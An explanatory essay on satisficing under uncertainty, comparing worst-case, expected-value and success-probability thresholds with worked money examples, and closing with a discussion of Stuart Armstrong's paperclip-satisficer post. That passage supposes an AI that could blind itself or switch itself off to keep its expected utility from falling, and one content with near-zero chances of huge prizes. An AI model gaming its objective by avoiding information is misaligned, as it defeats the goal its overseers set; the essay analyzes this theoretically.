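# Satisficing under uncertainty: how a chance of failure affects whether an action is good enough

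## Satisficing and the problem of uncertain outcomes

Satisficing means accepting an option because it reaches a threshold, whether or not it is the best available. Someone who buys the first winter coat that fits and costs less than $100 is satisficing, while someone who visits every shop in town to find the best coat for the money is maximizing. The American social scientist Herbert Simon brought the idea into economics in the 1950s, and psychologists and management researchers have used it since.

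Many choices have uncertain outcomes: a job may not last, an operation may fail, an investment may lose money. Such an option could turn out above or below the threshold, so a person who plans to accept whatever reaches the threshold still does not know whether to choose it. Several rules answer this question, but they disagree even about simple gambles.

### Simon's two-valued pay-off

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon proposed replacing the "economic man" of textbook theory with an agent who has limited information and computing power. Economic man knows his options, has a settled order of preference over their results, and can compute which option ranks highest. Simon saw no evidence that people facing a choice of any complexity perform the calculations the theory requires, or that they could.

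Simon had met the difficulty twenty years earlier. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) recalled a field study of public playgrounds in Milwaukee, where two agencies shared the work and their heads kept quarrelling over how much to spend on upkeep and how much on supervising play. The textbook method was to compare what an extra dollar would achieve in each use, but nobody could measure that.

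Simon simplified the problem for such an agent by setting the pay-off of an outcome, meaning its worth to the agent, at 1 if the outcome is satisfactory and 0 if it is not. In his example, a man selling a house regards $15,000 as an acceptable price, so any offer above that is satisfactory and any offer below it is unsatisfactory. Psychologists call this boundary the aspiration level. An economist would put it at the price that leaves the owner indifferent between selling and keeping the house.

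Simon himself raised an obvious objection to the two-valued pay-off. Offers of $16,000 and $25,000 both clear the boundary, yet any sensible seller prefers the second. He replied that the seller may never have both offers at once, since buyers often come one at a time and the seller must answer each before hearing from the next. (How the seller should set an acceptance price is a further, harder problem.) Simon also replied that two values may be a fair approximation to a finer scale if extra money above the boundary adds little to what the seller cares about. Neither reply covers a seller who has both offers at once and would put the extra $9,000 to good use, a difference that the two-valued pay-off leaves out.

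The simplification saves a lot of work. Simon tried it on two middle-game chess positions, looking eight moves ahead for each side. The rules allow about 10²⁴ continuations over that stretch. Because he looked for a move that led to clearly won positions rather than the best move, he had to examine fewer than 100 lines in each position.

Simon's 1955 paper does not contain the word "satisficing". He introduced it in a follow-up article a year later (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022, *Satisficing*). The word later took on a broader sense, including in Simon's own work, which covers any way of deciding that does not optimize. The problem of uncertain outcomes arises for the narrower sense, which requires a threshold.

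### Four ways to get $900

Suppose a person needs $900 and can choose one of four options. Option A gives her a 90% chance of $1,000 and otherwise nothing. Option B gives her $900 for certain. Option C gives her a 1% chance of $100,000 and otherwise nothing. Option D gives her a 90% chance of $900 and a 10% chance of $800.

Decision theorists call options like these prospects. A prospect lists the possible outcomes, each paired with its probability, and the probabilities add up to 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* writes the least favourable outcome first, so A becomes ($0, 0.1; $1,000, 0.9). A certain outcome is a prospect with one entry, so B is ($900, 1).

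Three numbers that one can compute from a prospect matter for what follows. Expected value is the average of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. If the outcomes are x₁ to xₙ and their probabilities p₁ to pₙ, it equals p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + … + pₙxₙ. For the four options:

- A: 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900
- B: 1 × $900 = $900
- C: 0.01 × $100,000 + 0.99 × $0 = $1,000
- D: 0.9 × $900 + 0.1 × $800 = $890

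An expected value need not be an amount that anyone can receive. A, for example, has an expected value of $900 but never pays $900. A person who took A a great many times would average roughly $900 per try, but she may have only one try.

Expected utility is the same average taken over the worth of each outcome to the agent, u(x), which need not be proportional to money: p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ). Daniel Bernoulli argued for this change in 1738 with an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* retells. A lottery ticket offers an even chance of 20,000 ducats or nothing, so its expected value is 10,000 ducats. Paying 9,000 ducats for the ticket makes sense for a rich man but not for a pauper. The prizes and the odds are the same for both men, so the difference must lie in what the money is worth to each.

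Calculating the expected utilities of A to D requires assuming a utility function. A common textbook choice is the square root of the dollar amount, which makes each further dollar worth less than the one before. The utility of $900 is then 30. A has an expected utility of 0.9 × √1,000, or about 28.5, and B has exactly 30. C falls to 0.01 × √100,000, or about 3.2, because $100,000 has only ten times the utility of $1,000. D has 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × √800, or about 29.8.

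The square root is an assumption about the person, and a different assumption can change the order of the options even if her ranking of the outcomes does not change. The same Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives the example of a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. She likes being dry without an umbrella best, being dry with one next, and being wet least. If those outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 4. If the utilities are 8, 4 and 2, she still ranks the outcomes the same way, but taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it has 4.4.

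The last of the three numbers is the probability of success, the total probability of the outcomes that reach the threshold. With a threshold of $900, it is 90% for A, 100% for B, 1% for C and 90% for D. It does not depend on how far an outcome is above or below the threshold, so A and D score the same even though A's bad outcome leaves the person with nothing and D's leaves her with $800.

| Option | Possible outcomes | Expected value | Expected utility (square root) | Probability of at least $900 |
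|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1,000 (90%), $0 (10%) | $900 | 28.5 | 90% |
| B | $900 (100%) | $900 | 30.0 | 100% |
| C | $100,000 (1%), $0 (99%) | $1,000 | 3.2 | 1% |
| D | $900 (90%), $800 (10%) | $890 | 29.8 | 90% |

An option's probability of success equals its expected utility if every outcome of at least $900 has a utility of 1 and every other outcome has a utility of 0, as in Simon's two-valued pay-off.

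### What it means for a prospect to reach a threshold

Whether a known outcome reaches a threshold is beyond dispute. If the threshold is $900, an outcome of $900 reaches it and one of $800 does not. A prospect has several possible amounts, and in A, C and D some of them reach the threshold while others fall short. Anyone judging whether A is good enough must first decide which feature of A to compare with the $900.

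Three main rules could determine whether an action with uncertain outcomes is good enough. The worst-case rule requires every possible outcome to reach the threshold. The expected-value rule requires the action's expected value, or expected utility, to reach the threshold. The success-probability rule requires the probability of reaching the threshold to be at least a set level, such as 90%.

B passes all three rules and is the only option that passes the worst-case rule. Under the expected-value rule, applied to dollars, A and C also pass, but D fails because its average payoff is $10 below the threshold. Under the success-probability rule with a required level of 90%, A and D also pass, but C fails. The expected-value rule therefore counts C as good enough, although it leaves the person with nothing 99 times in 100, and rejects D, which never pays less than $800.

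Simon (1953) listed all three as possible rules in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, a draft for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. His 1955 article kept only the demand that every outcome be satisfactory.

The person choosing among A to D has a threshold because she needs $900. If $800 will not pay her bill, she would still need $900 even if she had unlimited time to calculate. Her threshold is therefore different from one that exists to save effort, which she has little use for, since she has only four options, knows the probabilities, and can do the sums easily. Artinger and colleagues use the word "risk" for situations like this, in which the agent knows every outcome and its probability, and they regard optimization as the proper benchmark there. They see the strength of satisficing in situations where the agent cannot list the possible outcomes or cannot compute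 the best option, which is a fair account of thresholds that exist to save effort.

### Judging a decision and judging its result

Suppose she takes C and ends up with $100,000. The result is satisfactory, but C was still a poor way to get $900, since she passed over a certain $900 for a 1% chance. Similarly, if someone takes A and ends up with nothing, the result is unsatisfactory, but that alone does not show that A was a bad choice. Whether an action is good enough depends on its prospect, which the agent can assess before she acts, while the result can be judged only afterward.

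Decision analysts regard the distinction as elementary. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) quote the psychologist Ward Edwards, who held that a decision "is therefore a bet" and should be judged by the stakes and the odds. They argue that information that arrives after a decision has no bearing on how well the person decided, because it could not have helped her decide.

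People find it hard to ignore the outcome when they judge a decision. In their first experiment, Baron and Hershey asked 20 students to rate medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician goes ahead with a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but kills 8% of patients. The students gave the decision an average of 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died, though the odds were the same in both versions. Every student saw both versions, and many remembered their earlier answer and repeated it, which probably shrank the difference. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart case with 692 people, each of whom read only one version, and found a larger effect. The effect appeared even among participants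 who said that outcomes should not count.

Baron and Hershey specify when results are legitimate evidence, as they sometimes are. An observer who does not know the odds the decision-maker faced can learn something about them from the result. Suppose he thinks it equally likely that C's chance of paying was 1% or 20%. After seeing it pay once, he should think 20% twenty times as likely as 1%. A result can also improve a person's estimates for similar choices later. But if everyone already knows that the chance was 1%, they learn nothing about the choice from a win. According to an article in Amstat News (2026), good outcomes deserve as close an audit as bad ones, because people who succeed by a shaky process are likely to use it again.

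### Which passing action to take

Often more than one option is good enough, and the agent can take only one. Simon proposed that people usually examine options one after another and take the first satisfactory one they find. A chess player who sees a forced mate, for example, plays it without checking whether there is another. In his Nobel lecture, Simon made it part of the definition of satisficing that the search ends when an option meets the aspiration level.

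If no option meets the threshold, the agent can lower it or look for options she had not considered. When Simon tried out a problem on students and friends, they strongly preferred to look for new options. One of the alternatives could bring either a very large profit or ruin, with no way to compute the odds. They disliked it and tried to invent safer alternatives instead of choosing from the list.

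If a person takes the first option that passes, her choice depends heavily on the order in which she looks. Under the expected-value rule, a person who looks at C first will take C. Under the success-probability rule at 90%, a person who looks at D first will take D, although B never pays less than D and sometimes pays $100 more. If D was the only offer available and would have lapsed while she looked for others, there is little to criticize in her choice. If she had all four options in front of her, taking D was a mistake in how she chose among the passing options. She could correct it without changing the 90% rule, for instance by using the rule to draw up a shortlist and then choosing the best option on it. Artinger and colleagues describe a formal model of this two-stage kind.

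Simon had a good reason for stopping the search at the first action certain to succeed. If outcomes are either satisfactory or unsatisfactory, and every possible outcome of an action is satisfactory, no other action can be better. But if a rule allows actions that might fail, the agent may gain by continuing to search. For example, a person who has found D has a 90% chance of getting her $900, and another option may offer a better chance, as B does.

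## Requiring every possible outcome to be good enough

Under the worst-case rule, an action is good enough only if it is certain to succeed. Simon stated the rule in 1955 as a two-step search, which he labelled rule D. The agent first looks for a set of outcomes that are all satisfactory, and then for an action whose possible outcomes all belong to that set. In symbols, action a is good enough if Sₐ ⊆ S′, where Sₐ is the set of a's possible outcomes and S′ is the set of satisfactory outcomes.

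For the person who needs $900, this requirement leaves only B, since A and C could each pay $0 and D could pay $800. One unsatisfactory outcome rules an action out, however good the others are, so raising C's prize to $1 billion would make no difference.

### How the search works in chess

Simon began with the outcomes because this saves the agent a lot of investigation. At the start, an agent may know so little that any action might lead to any outcome. The agent can pick out some outcomes that would satisfy him and investigate only the actions that might lead to them, instead of trying to trace all the consequences of every action.

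Simon thought that chess players choose many of their moves in this way. Suppose White is about to make his 20th move and is thinking about positions that might arise by the 30th. He proceeds as follows:

1. He picks out some positions that are clearly won for him.
2. He tentatively chooses a move that leads to one of them if Black replies in a certain way.
3. He considers Black's other replies. Some may lead to positions that he had not thought of but now recognizes as won, and he adds these to his set.
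4. If he finds a reply that lets Black escape to a position that is not clearly won for White, he can drop the move and try another. If he finds no such reply, he plays the move.

This procedure reduced about 10²⁴ legal continuations to fewer than 100 in each of Simon's two test positions. White can abandon a move as soon as he finds one good reply for Black. He also doesn't need to score positions on a fine scale, only to notice when a won position has become drawn or lost. Simon described his figures as rough, and two positions are a small sample. The reduction also depends on the player's skill. If he can recognize only a few of the won positions, he will have to look much further ahead.

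In chess, White has good reason to insist that a move work against every reply, because the opponent chooses the reply and will look for the one that hurts White most. Nobody chooses the outcome of A in order to leave the person with nothing, so the same strictness is harder to justify for A, especially if the bad outcome is rare.

### Why the rule needs no probabilities

To apply the worst-case rule, the agent needs to know which outcomes an action could have, but not how likely they are. This is an advantage when probabilities are hard to estimate. However, the rule treats large and small risks alike. If A's chance of paying nothing fell from 10% to one in a million, A would still fail. The agent also needs a complete list of outcomes, because a dangerous action can pass if he overlooks a way it might go wrong.

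The max-min rule, which Simon counted among the "classical" concepts of rationality, ignores probabilities too. It tells the agent to find the worst possible outcome of each action and take the action whose worst outcome is best. The worst outcomes of A, B, C and D are $0, $900, $0 and $800, so max-min also selects B. But the two rules give different answers if the list of options changes:

- If B is unavailable, max-min selects D, because $800 is better than $0. Under the worst-case rule, nothing is good enough.
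- If someone adds a certain $950 to the list, max-min selects it. Under the worst-case rule, B is still good enough, and a person who comes across B first can stop looking.

If any action passes the worst-case rule, the max-min choice does too, because its worst outcome is at least as good as any other action's. But to find the max-min choice, the agent has to examine the worst case of every action, and satisficing was meant to spare him that work.

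### When no action passes

In the example, B is certain to pay $900, but a real payer can go bankrupt and a real bank transfer can fail. If every available action has some chance of paying less than $900, none of them passes. The rule then cannot help the person choose, because an almost certain $900 fails just as C does. Simon acknowledged that his procedure might find no solution, and he described two ways to deal with this.

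One option is to lower the threshold. Simon suggested that people raise their threshold when satisfactory options are easy to find and lower it when they are hard to find, until something passes. If B is unavailable, for example, lowering the threshold from $900 to $800 allows D to pass. This works well for Simon's house seller, who can start with a high price and adjust it as offers come in, without calculating any probabilities. It works badly for someone with a $900 bill, because lowering her threshold doesn't reduce what she owes. It also fails when every action carries a small risk of total loss, because the threshold would have to fall to $0 before anything passed, and then every action would pass, including C.

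The other response is to look for new actions. Simon's students and friends did this when he asked them about a hot-dog stand problem, devised by the economist Franco Modigliani, in which one option could bring either a very large profit or ruin. Simon called this evidence "crude empiricism" and did not report how many people he had asked.

New actions of this kind are often available. If the person can get only A, she might offer to sell it to a friend for a guaranteed $900. Since A has an expected value of $900, the friend would break even on average, and the person would have turned A into B. Insurance also moves a risk to someone who can bear it more easily. But the friend might fail to pay, and so might an insurer. Searching for a new action can make the risk much smaller, but if any risk disqualifies an action, the new one will usually be disqualified too.

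Simon called an agent more persistent the more it searches for new options instead of lowering its threshold. He saw that an agent could calculate how persistent to be if it knew how much effort the search would take and could weigh that against the benefit. His central argument was that people generally do not know how much effort it would take, so they have to use their judgment to choose between searching and lowering the threshold.

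### A separate threshold for each state of the world

Simon also proposed rule E, for pay-offs with several parts. A person comparing jobs may care about salary, climate and prestige, and may set a threshold for each. Simon noticed that an uncertain action can be described in the same way, with each possible result as one part of its pay-off, so that action D becomes ($900, $800). He thought it most plausible to use the same threshold for every part. That threshold is then a minimum guaranteed pay-off, and the verdicts on actions A to D are the same as under rule D.

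The threshold can vary with the state of the world, which is how things beyond the agent's control turn out, such as a good or a bad market. In Güth's (2008) *Prior-Free Optimality and Satisficing*, an action is good enough if its pay-off in each state reaches the threshold for that state.

Güth's example is an investor who divides a sum of money, e, between a safe bond and a risky asset. Each dollar in the bond repays r. Each dollar in the risky asset repays l in a bad market, which is less than a dollar, and h in a good market, which is more than r. If he puts c dollars into the risky asset, he ends up with r(e − c) + lc in a bad market and r(e − c) + hc in a good one. Let his thresholds for these amounts be k₁ in a bad market and k₂ in a good one. Rearranging the two conditions gives the range of c that satisfies both:

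(k₂ − re) / (h − r) ≤ c ≤ (re − k₁) / (r − l)

Suppose he has $1,000, the bond repays $1.10 per dollar, and the risky asset repays $0.50 in a bad market and $1.50 in a good one. He wants at least $900 in a bad market and $1,200 in a good one. He must put at least $250 into the risky asset to reach $1,200 in a good market, and at most about $333 to keep $900 in a bad one. If he invests $300 in it, he ends up with either $920 or $1,220, and both are good enough. If he used a single threshold of $1,200 for both markets, no division of his money would be good enough, because he cannot get more than $1,100 in a bad market.

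The investor has accepted a risky investment without knowing how likely a bad market is. His thresholds can conflict, though. If he wanted $1,300 in a good market, he would have to put at least $500 into the risky asset, which would leave him with $800 or less in a bad one. Güth expects people in this position to adjust their thresholds and try again. Thresholds can also be too easy to meet. If he wanted only $500 in a bad market and $1,100 in a good one, every way of dividing the money would meet both.

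The result therefore depends heavily on how the agent sets the thresholds. Suppose A pays $1,000 in a good market and nothing in a bad one. If the thresholds are $900 in a good market and $0 in a bad one, A passes, and it would still pass if good markets were as rare as C's prize. A business that can cut its costs in a slump may reasonably accept less in a bad market. The person with the $900 bill has no such reason to accept less, since she owes the same amount in either market. Probabilities can also influence the thresholds. Di Cagno, Galliera and colleagues (2016) tested the approach on 302 participants in *(Sub) Optimality and (Non) Optimal Satisficing in Risky Decision Experiments*, and note that a person may aim higher in the state she thinks more likely.

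If D pays $900 in a good market and $800 in a bad one, it meets thresholds of exactly those amounts, even though B also meets them and is plainly better. The agent can remove options like D without using probabilities, by checking whether another option does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. Güth points out that if any action meets all the thresholds, at least one action that remains after this check meets them too.

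### Ignoring very unlikely outcomes

A more obvious fix is to treat very unlikely outcomes as if they were impossible. The agent chooses a cut-off, such as one in a million, ignores every outcome less likely than that, and requires all the others to be satisfactory. If B has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing because the bank collapses, it passes again, while A, C and D still do not. Risk managers call a risk that is small enough to ignore *de minimis*.

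The agent now needs probabilities accurate enough to tell which side of the cut-off an outcome is on. He also has to choose the cut-off, and any exact figure looks arbitrary. Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020), in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, quote the philosopher Martin Peterson, who asked why anyone should ignore a lifetime risk of 1 in a million but not one of 1.00001 in a million. Peterson answered that the limit is vague, like the limit of "tall", but that many risks are still clearly on one side of it. Lundgren and Stefánsson reply that even a vague limit has to vary with the situation, because a risk that hardly matters to a group of 100 people may matter a great deal when billions bear it.

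They also object that ignoring a small risk makes a safe option and a slightly risky one look equally good. In their example, an analyst compares two playground paints that are identical except that one could cause cancer in children with a very rare condition. If he ignores that risk, he has no reason to prefer the safer paint. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, similarly argues that an agent who ignores small risks will be indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one. These objections are weaker against a satisficing rule than against a rule that ranks options. The analyst can say that both paints are good enough and still choose the safer one, if he then considers the risks he ignored.

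Small risks can also add up. Suppose a chemical gives each of 10 million people a one-in-a-million chance of dying. In a town of 1,000 people, the chance that anyone dies is about 1 in 1,000, so an official whose cut-off is to ignore risks below 1 in 500 would ignore it. If the officials in all 10,000 towns do the same, about ten people will die on average. Risks accumulate over time too. A person who takes a 1-in-1,000 risk of harm every day has about a 31% chance of being harmed within a year. Pruss (2022), in *How to discount small probabilities*, suggests applying the cut-off to a whole plan of action instead of to each decision, so that repeated risks count together. But then the agent has to foresee all the later decisions. Lundgren and Stefánsson argue that people with limited information cannot do this, and those are the people for whom Simon designed his rule.

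The verdict can also depend on how finely the agent divides the outcomes, a problem that Barrington considers inescapable. Suppose the cut-off is 5%, and A's 10% chance of paying nothing consists of a 4% chance that the payer goes bankrupt, a 3% chance that he disputes the debt and a 3% chance that he disappears. A passes if the agent treats these as three outcomes, because each is below the cut-off, but fails if she treats them as the single outcome "she gets nothing".

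Grouping outcomes by the amount they pay solves the problem for A but not in general. Pruss describes a game that pays a whole number of dollars, chosen at random between −1 and some large number. If the largest prize is $998, there are 1,000 equally likely outcomes, and a cut-off of 1 in 500 removes all of them. Because no outcomes remain, "every remaining outcome is at least $900" is trivially true, and the game would pass the worst-case rule even though the chance of winning at least $900 is below 10%.

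An agent could stop ignoring outcomes once their total probability reached the cut-off, but would then have to decide whether to start with the lowest pay-offs, the highest or some in between. Pruss trims both ends equally. For a cut-off ε, he finds the highest value t such that the chance of getting less than t is at most ε/2, and counts every pay-off below t as t. He trims the highest pay-offs in the same way.

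Pruss designed this method for calculating expected values, but it also works with the worst-case rule. After trimming, the worst possible pay-off is t, so an action passes if t is at least $900. This happens exactly when the chance of getting less than $900 is no more than ε/2. If ε is 2%, an action needs at least a 99% chance of paying $900 or more, so the repaired worst-case rule is the success-probability rule with a required level of 99%.

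## Applying the threshold to expected value

Under the worst-case rule, a good outcome can never make up for a bad one. Under the expected-value rule it can, because the agent averages the outcomes before comparing anything with the threshold. An action is good enough if its expected utility is at least the utility of the threshold:

E[u(X)] ≥ u(t)

Here X is the uncertain outcome, t is the threshold, u is the agent's utility function and E is the average weighted by probability. If utility is proportional to money, the person who needs $900 can compare each option's expected dollar value directly with $900, and only D fails.

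This rule handles small risks better. If A's chance of paying nothing fell to one in a million, its expected value would rise to almost $1,000, and it would pass easily. The rule's rejection of D is stranger. D never pays more than $900, so no higher payoff makes up for the times it pays $100 less.

### The largest tolerable chance of failure

Suppose a prospect has a good outcome g, which reaches the threshold, and a bad outcome b, which does not. If the chance of the bad outcome is q, the prospect passes when

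(1 − q)u(g) + q·u(b) ≥ u(t)

Collecting the terms in q gives u(g) − u(t) ≥ q[u(g) − u(b)], and dividing by the bracket gives the largest chance of failure that the rule allows:

q ≤ (u(g) − u(t)) / (u(g) − u(b))

The numerator is the amount by which the good outcome exceeds the threshold, and the denominator is the difference between the good and bad outcomes. For A, with utility proportional to money, the limit is 100/1,000, or 10%, which is exactly A's chance of failure. C's prize is so large that its limit is 99,100/100,000, or 99.1%, slightly above its 99% chance of failure. D's limit is zero because its good outcome does not exceed the threshold.

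The person can accept a higher chance of failure if the outcome of failure is less bad. If A paid $500 instead of nothing when it failed, she could accept up to a 20% chance of failure, and if it paid $800, she could accept up to 50%.

With a one-in-a-million chance that the payer defaults, B's expected value is slightly below $900, so B fails, as it did under the worst-case rule. But under the expected-value rule, B would pass again if the payer offered an extra tenth of a cent.

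### How risk aversion changes the verdict

With the square-root utility function, the threshold of $900 has a utility of 30. A's expected utility is only 28.5, so A now falls short. Its limit has dropped to (31.6 − 30)/31.6, or about 5%, because the $100 above the threshold adds little utility compared with the first $900. C's limit is about 90%, but its chance of failure is 99%, so it falls short too. D falls short as before, and only B passes.

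A prospect's certainty equivalent is the guaranteed amount that the agent values exactly as much. A's expected utility is 28.46, so its certainty equivalent is 28.46², or $810. Since more money always has more utility, an expected utility of at least u($900) means the same thing as a certainty equivalent of at least $900. The person is therefore asking whether she would give up a guaranteed $900 for the gamble.

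| Option | Certainty equivalent, utility proportional to money | Certainty equivalent, square-root utility | Certainty equivalent, squared utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $900 | $810 | $949 |
| B | $900 | $900 | $900 |
| C | $1,000 | $10 | $10,000 |
| D | $890 | $890 | $891 |

In the last column, utility is the square of the dollar amount, so each extra dollar adds more utility than the one before. A person with this utility function likes risk and could accept A with a failure rate as high as 19%. She would still reject D, as would anyone whose utility increases with money, because D has no outcome better than the threshold.

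A risk-averse person's utility function flattens as money increases, so an action's certainty equivalent is never above its expected value in dollars. If the certainty equivalent meets her threshold, the expected value does too, but the reverse isn't always true.

*The Optimality of Satisficing Solutions* (Hansson and Mayer, 1988) gives a case where the user's attitude to risk reverses the decision. A computer program is solving a puzzle, and shorter solutions are better. It can take a guaranteed solution of 55 moves, or toss a coin for one of 10 moves or one of 90. The gamble has a better expected length, at 50 moves. But a cautious user might assign utilities of 1 to 10 moves, 0.6 to 55 and 0 to 90. The gamble then has an expected utility of 0.5, so the user takes the guaranteed solution. A user who is desperate for a short solution might give 55 moves a utility of only 0.1 and prefer to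 gamble.

If the threshold is 55 moves, then by the formula the cautious user can accept at most a 40% chance of the 90-move solution, and the desperate user at most 90%. The coin gives a 50% chance, so it is good enough only for the desperate user. Neither user is wrong about the odds, and they agree that 10 moves is best and 90 is worst.

With Simon's two-valued pay-off, the threshold has a utility of 1 and no prize is worth more, so an action's expected utility can reach 1 only if success is certain. The expected-utility rule then becomes the worst-case rule, as it does with any utility function that is flat above the threshold. To accept any chance of failure, someone with Simon's pay-off must require an expected utility below 1, such as 0.9.

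### Rescaling the threshold with the utility function

A utility of 30 has no meaning by itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an agent's preferences among prospects determine her utility function only up to a positive affine transformation, so multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same number to all of them, leaves her preferences unchanged. Similarly, a thermostat set to 20 keeps a house comfortable if the scale is Celsius, but well below freezing if it is Fahrenheit.

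If the person multiplies her square-root utilities by 10 and adds 50, the utility of $900 becomes 350, and C's expected utility rises from about 3 to about 82. C still fails if she raises the threshold to 350 as well. If she left it at 30, C would pass, and so would a certain payment of nothing, which now has a utility of 50.

Writing the threshold as u(t) prevents this mistake, because it fixes an amount of money and calculates the utility from it. The formula for tolerable failure also avoids the mistake, because the subtractions cancel the added 50 and the division cancels the factor of 10. In *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024) design AI agents that aim for an acceptable expected total instead of the largest one. They note that such rescaling doesn't affect most of their method either.

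Some writers state the threshold as a bare number. A forum question, *Is there a trick to write a utility satisficer as a utility maximizer?*, puts all utilities between 0 and 1 and sets the threshold at ½. If 0 is the worst possible outcome and 1 the best, an action passes when the agent likes it at least as much as a coin toss between the two. This standard can be demanding or very lax, depending on how bad the worst outcome is. Adding a far worse outcome and stretching the scale to fit it may also let actions pass that used to fail, although nothing about them has changed.

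Unlike rescaling, replacing a utility function with one of a different shape can change whether an action is good enough, as taking the square root did for A.

### When an average is the right thing to look at

The expected-value rule suits an agent who receives many small pay-offs and needs only their total to be large enough. *Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems* (Reverdy, Srivastava and Leonard, 2015) studies agents that choose repeatedly among options with unknown pay-offs, like a gambler facing a row of slot machines. In one version of the problem, an option is satisfactory if its mean pay-off reaches a threshold, however widely the individual pay-offs vary. The paper's example is a foraging animal that must eat a minimum amount each day and finds food a little at a time. If each pay-off has to meet the need by itself, the paper applies a threshold to the probability of success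 instead.

The person with the $900 bill is in the second position, since she chooses once. Suppose instead that she could split A into 100 independent gambles, each with a 90% chance of $10. The expected total is still $900, and she would have a 99.9% chance of getting at least $800. But her chance of getting at least $900 would be only about 58%, compared with 90% if she took A in one piece. Splitting the gamble pulls the total toward its average, which is exactly the amount she needs, so she would fall a little short nearly half the time. If she needed only $850, splitting A would raise her chance of success from 90% to about 96%.

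The animal therefore needs a mean somewhat above its daily requirement, even with many small rewards. But for someone who chooses only once, requiring a higher mean can lead to a riskier choice. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026), a study of learning agents, describes a threshold halfway between the best and second-best true means. Only the best option can pass it, so satisficing becomes the same as optimizing. For A to D in dollars, this threshold is $950, and only C passes. A cautious person who raised her threshold from $900 to $950, hoping for a margin of safety, would have to reject the certain $900 and take a 1% chance of $100,000.

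She could also make D acceptable by adding risk. Dima and colleagues let their agents choose at random between actions, with probabilities that bring the expected total into the acceptable range. The person could put one red ball and ten white ones in a bag and draw one, taking C if it is red and D if it is white. This plan has an expected value of $900, so it is acceptable, although D alone is not. But it lowers her chance of getting at least $900 from 90% to 82%.

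### The dispute over paperclips

The difference between a satisfactory average and a satisfactory outcome led to an argument in the comments on *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, a forum post by the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong (2011). His example is an AI that makes paperclips, a standard illustration of a harmless-sounding goal that a machine might pursue without limit. The AI's utility is proportional to the number of paperclips, and its threshold is an expected utility of 9, so a 90% chance of having built ten paperclips is enough. The numbers match those of option A if each paperclip stands for $100.

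The post is mainly about whether such an AI would turn itself into a maximizer, but some readers asked what would satisfy it. One commenter imagined a choice between 20 paperclips for certain and a gamble with a 90% chance of 3↑↑↑3 paperclips and a 10% chance of none. (3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents, 3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3 and so on, containing more than seven trillion 3s.) The commenter thought that a maximizer would probably gamble, while a satisficer would "definitely" prefer the 20.

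Armstrong disagreed. Both options have an expected utility above 9, so the AI could just as easily take either and would need a tie-breaker. A commenter objected that the gamble had a 10% chance of failing to satisfy. Armstrong replied that the gamble "already satisfies", because choosing it raises the expected utility above the target, which is all the AI set out to do.

The apology was hardly necessary, since the commenter and Armstrong were each right by their own criterion. The commenter applied the threshold of 9 to the number of paperclips the AI ends up with, which is zero one time in ten. Armstrong applied it to expected utility, a single number that the AI can calculate before it acts. That number already accounts for the 10% chance of failure and is still far above 9.

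Armstrong's example makes the two criteria easy to confuse, because a 90% chance of ten paperclips would also meet a requirement of 90% confidence. But it satisfies Armstrong's AI because its expected value is 9. A 45% chance of 20 paperclips has the same expected value, so it would satisfy the AI just as well, even though it is more likely to produce nothing than to reach the target.

The commenters' criterion does not quite support their conclusion either. If the AI needs a 90% chance of at least nine paperclips, both the gamble and the certain 20 pass. To make the AI "definitely" prefer the 20, they would have to require a chance above 90%, or add that the AI should take the passing option most likely to succeed.

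Another exchange came close to that second idea. A commenter suggested that the AI should favor the 20 paperclips because they were guaranteed to keep it satisfied. Armstrong answered that the AI only has to take a satisfactory action, not stay satisfied afterward. He had tried and failed to design an agent that would stay satisfied. If the AI had to keep its expected utility above 9 at all later times, it could blind itself or switch itself off as soon as it reached the target, so that no bad news could reach it.

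The person who chooses A could use the same trick. Suppose the result comes in an envelope. The expected value is $900 until she opens it, when it becomes either $1,000 or nothing. She could keep the expected value at $900 forever by leaving the envelope shut, but her bill would remain unpaid. Armstrong's point is a good objection to requiring a high expected utility at every moment, but not to a threshold on the actual number of paperclips, because refusing to look doesn't change how many paperclips the AI has.

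### Tiny chances of enormous prizes

Another comment under the post gave a harder case for the expected-value rule. If the target is 9 paperclips, the AI would be content with a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of making 10¹⁰¹, because the expected number is 10. That chance is about the same as a person's chance of guessing 332 coin tosses in a row. In practice the AI would make no paperclips, but it would still have done enough by its own standard. C is a mild version of the same gamble.

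If failure has a utility of zero, the formula for tolerable failure implies that the chance of success must be at least u(t)/u(g). When u(g) can grow without limit, a large enough prize makes any chance of success above zero acceptable. Ordinary risk aversion only increases the prize required. With square-root utility, the person who needs $900 would reject a 1% chance of $100,000 but accept a 1% chance of $9 million. An AI with square-root utility and a target of nine paperclips would accept the 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance if the prize were 9 × 10²⁰⁰ paperclips.

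A utility function with an upper bound does stop this. If no outcome can be worth more than M, the chance of success must be at least u(t)/M, however large the prize. A commenter on Armstrong's post mentioned such a function, in which n paperclips have a utility of n/(n + 1). The utility of nine paperclips is then 0.9 and the bound is 1, so the AI needs a chance of success above 90%. It would accept the certain 20 paperclips but reject both the 10⁻¹⁰⁰ gamble and the 90% chance of 3↑↑↑3 paperclips, whose expected utility is just under 0.9.

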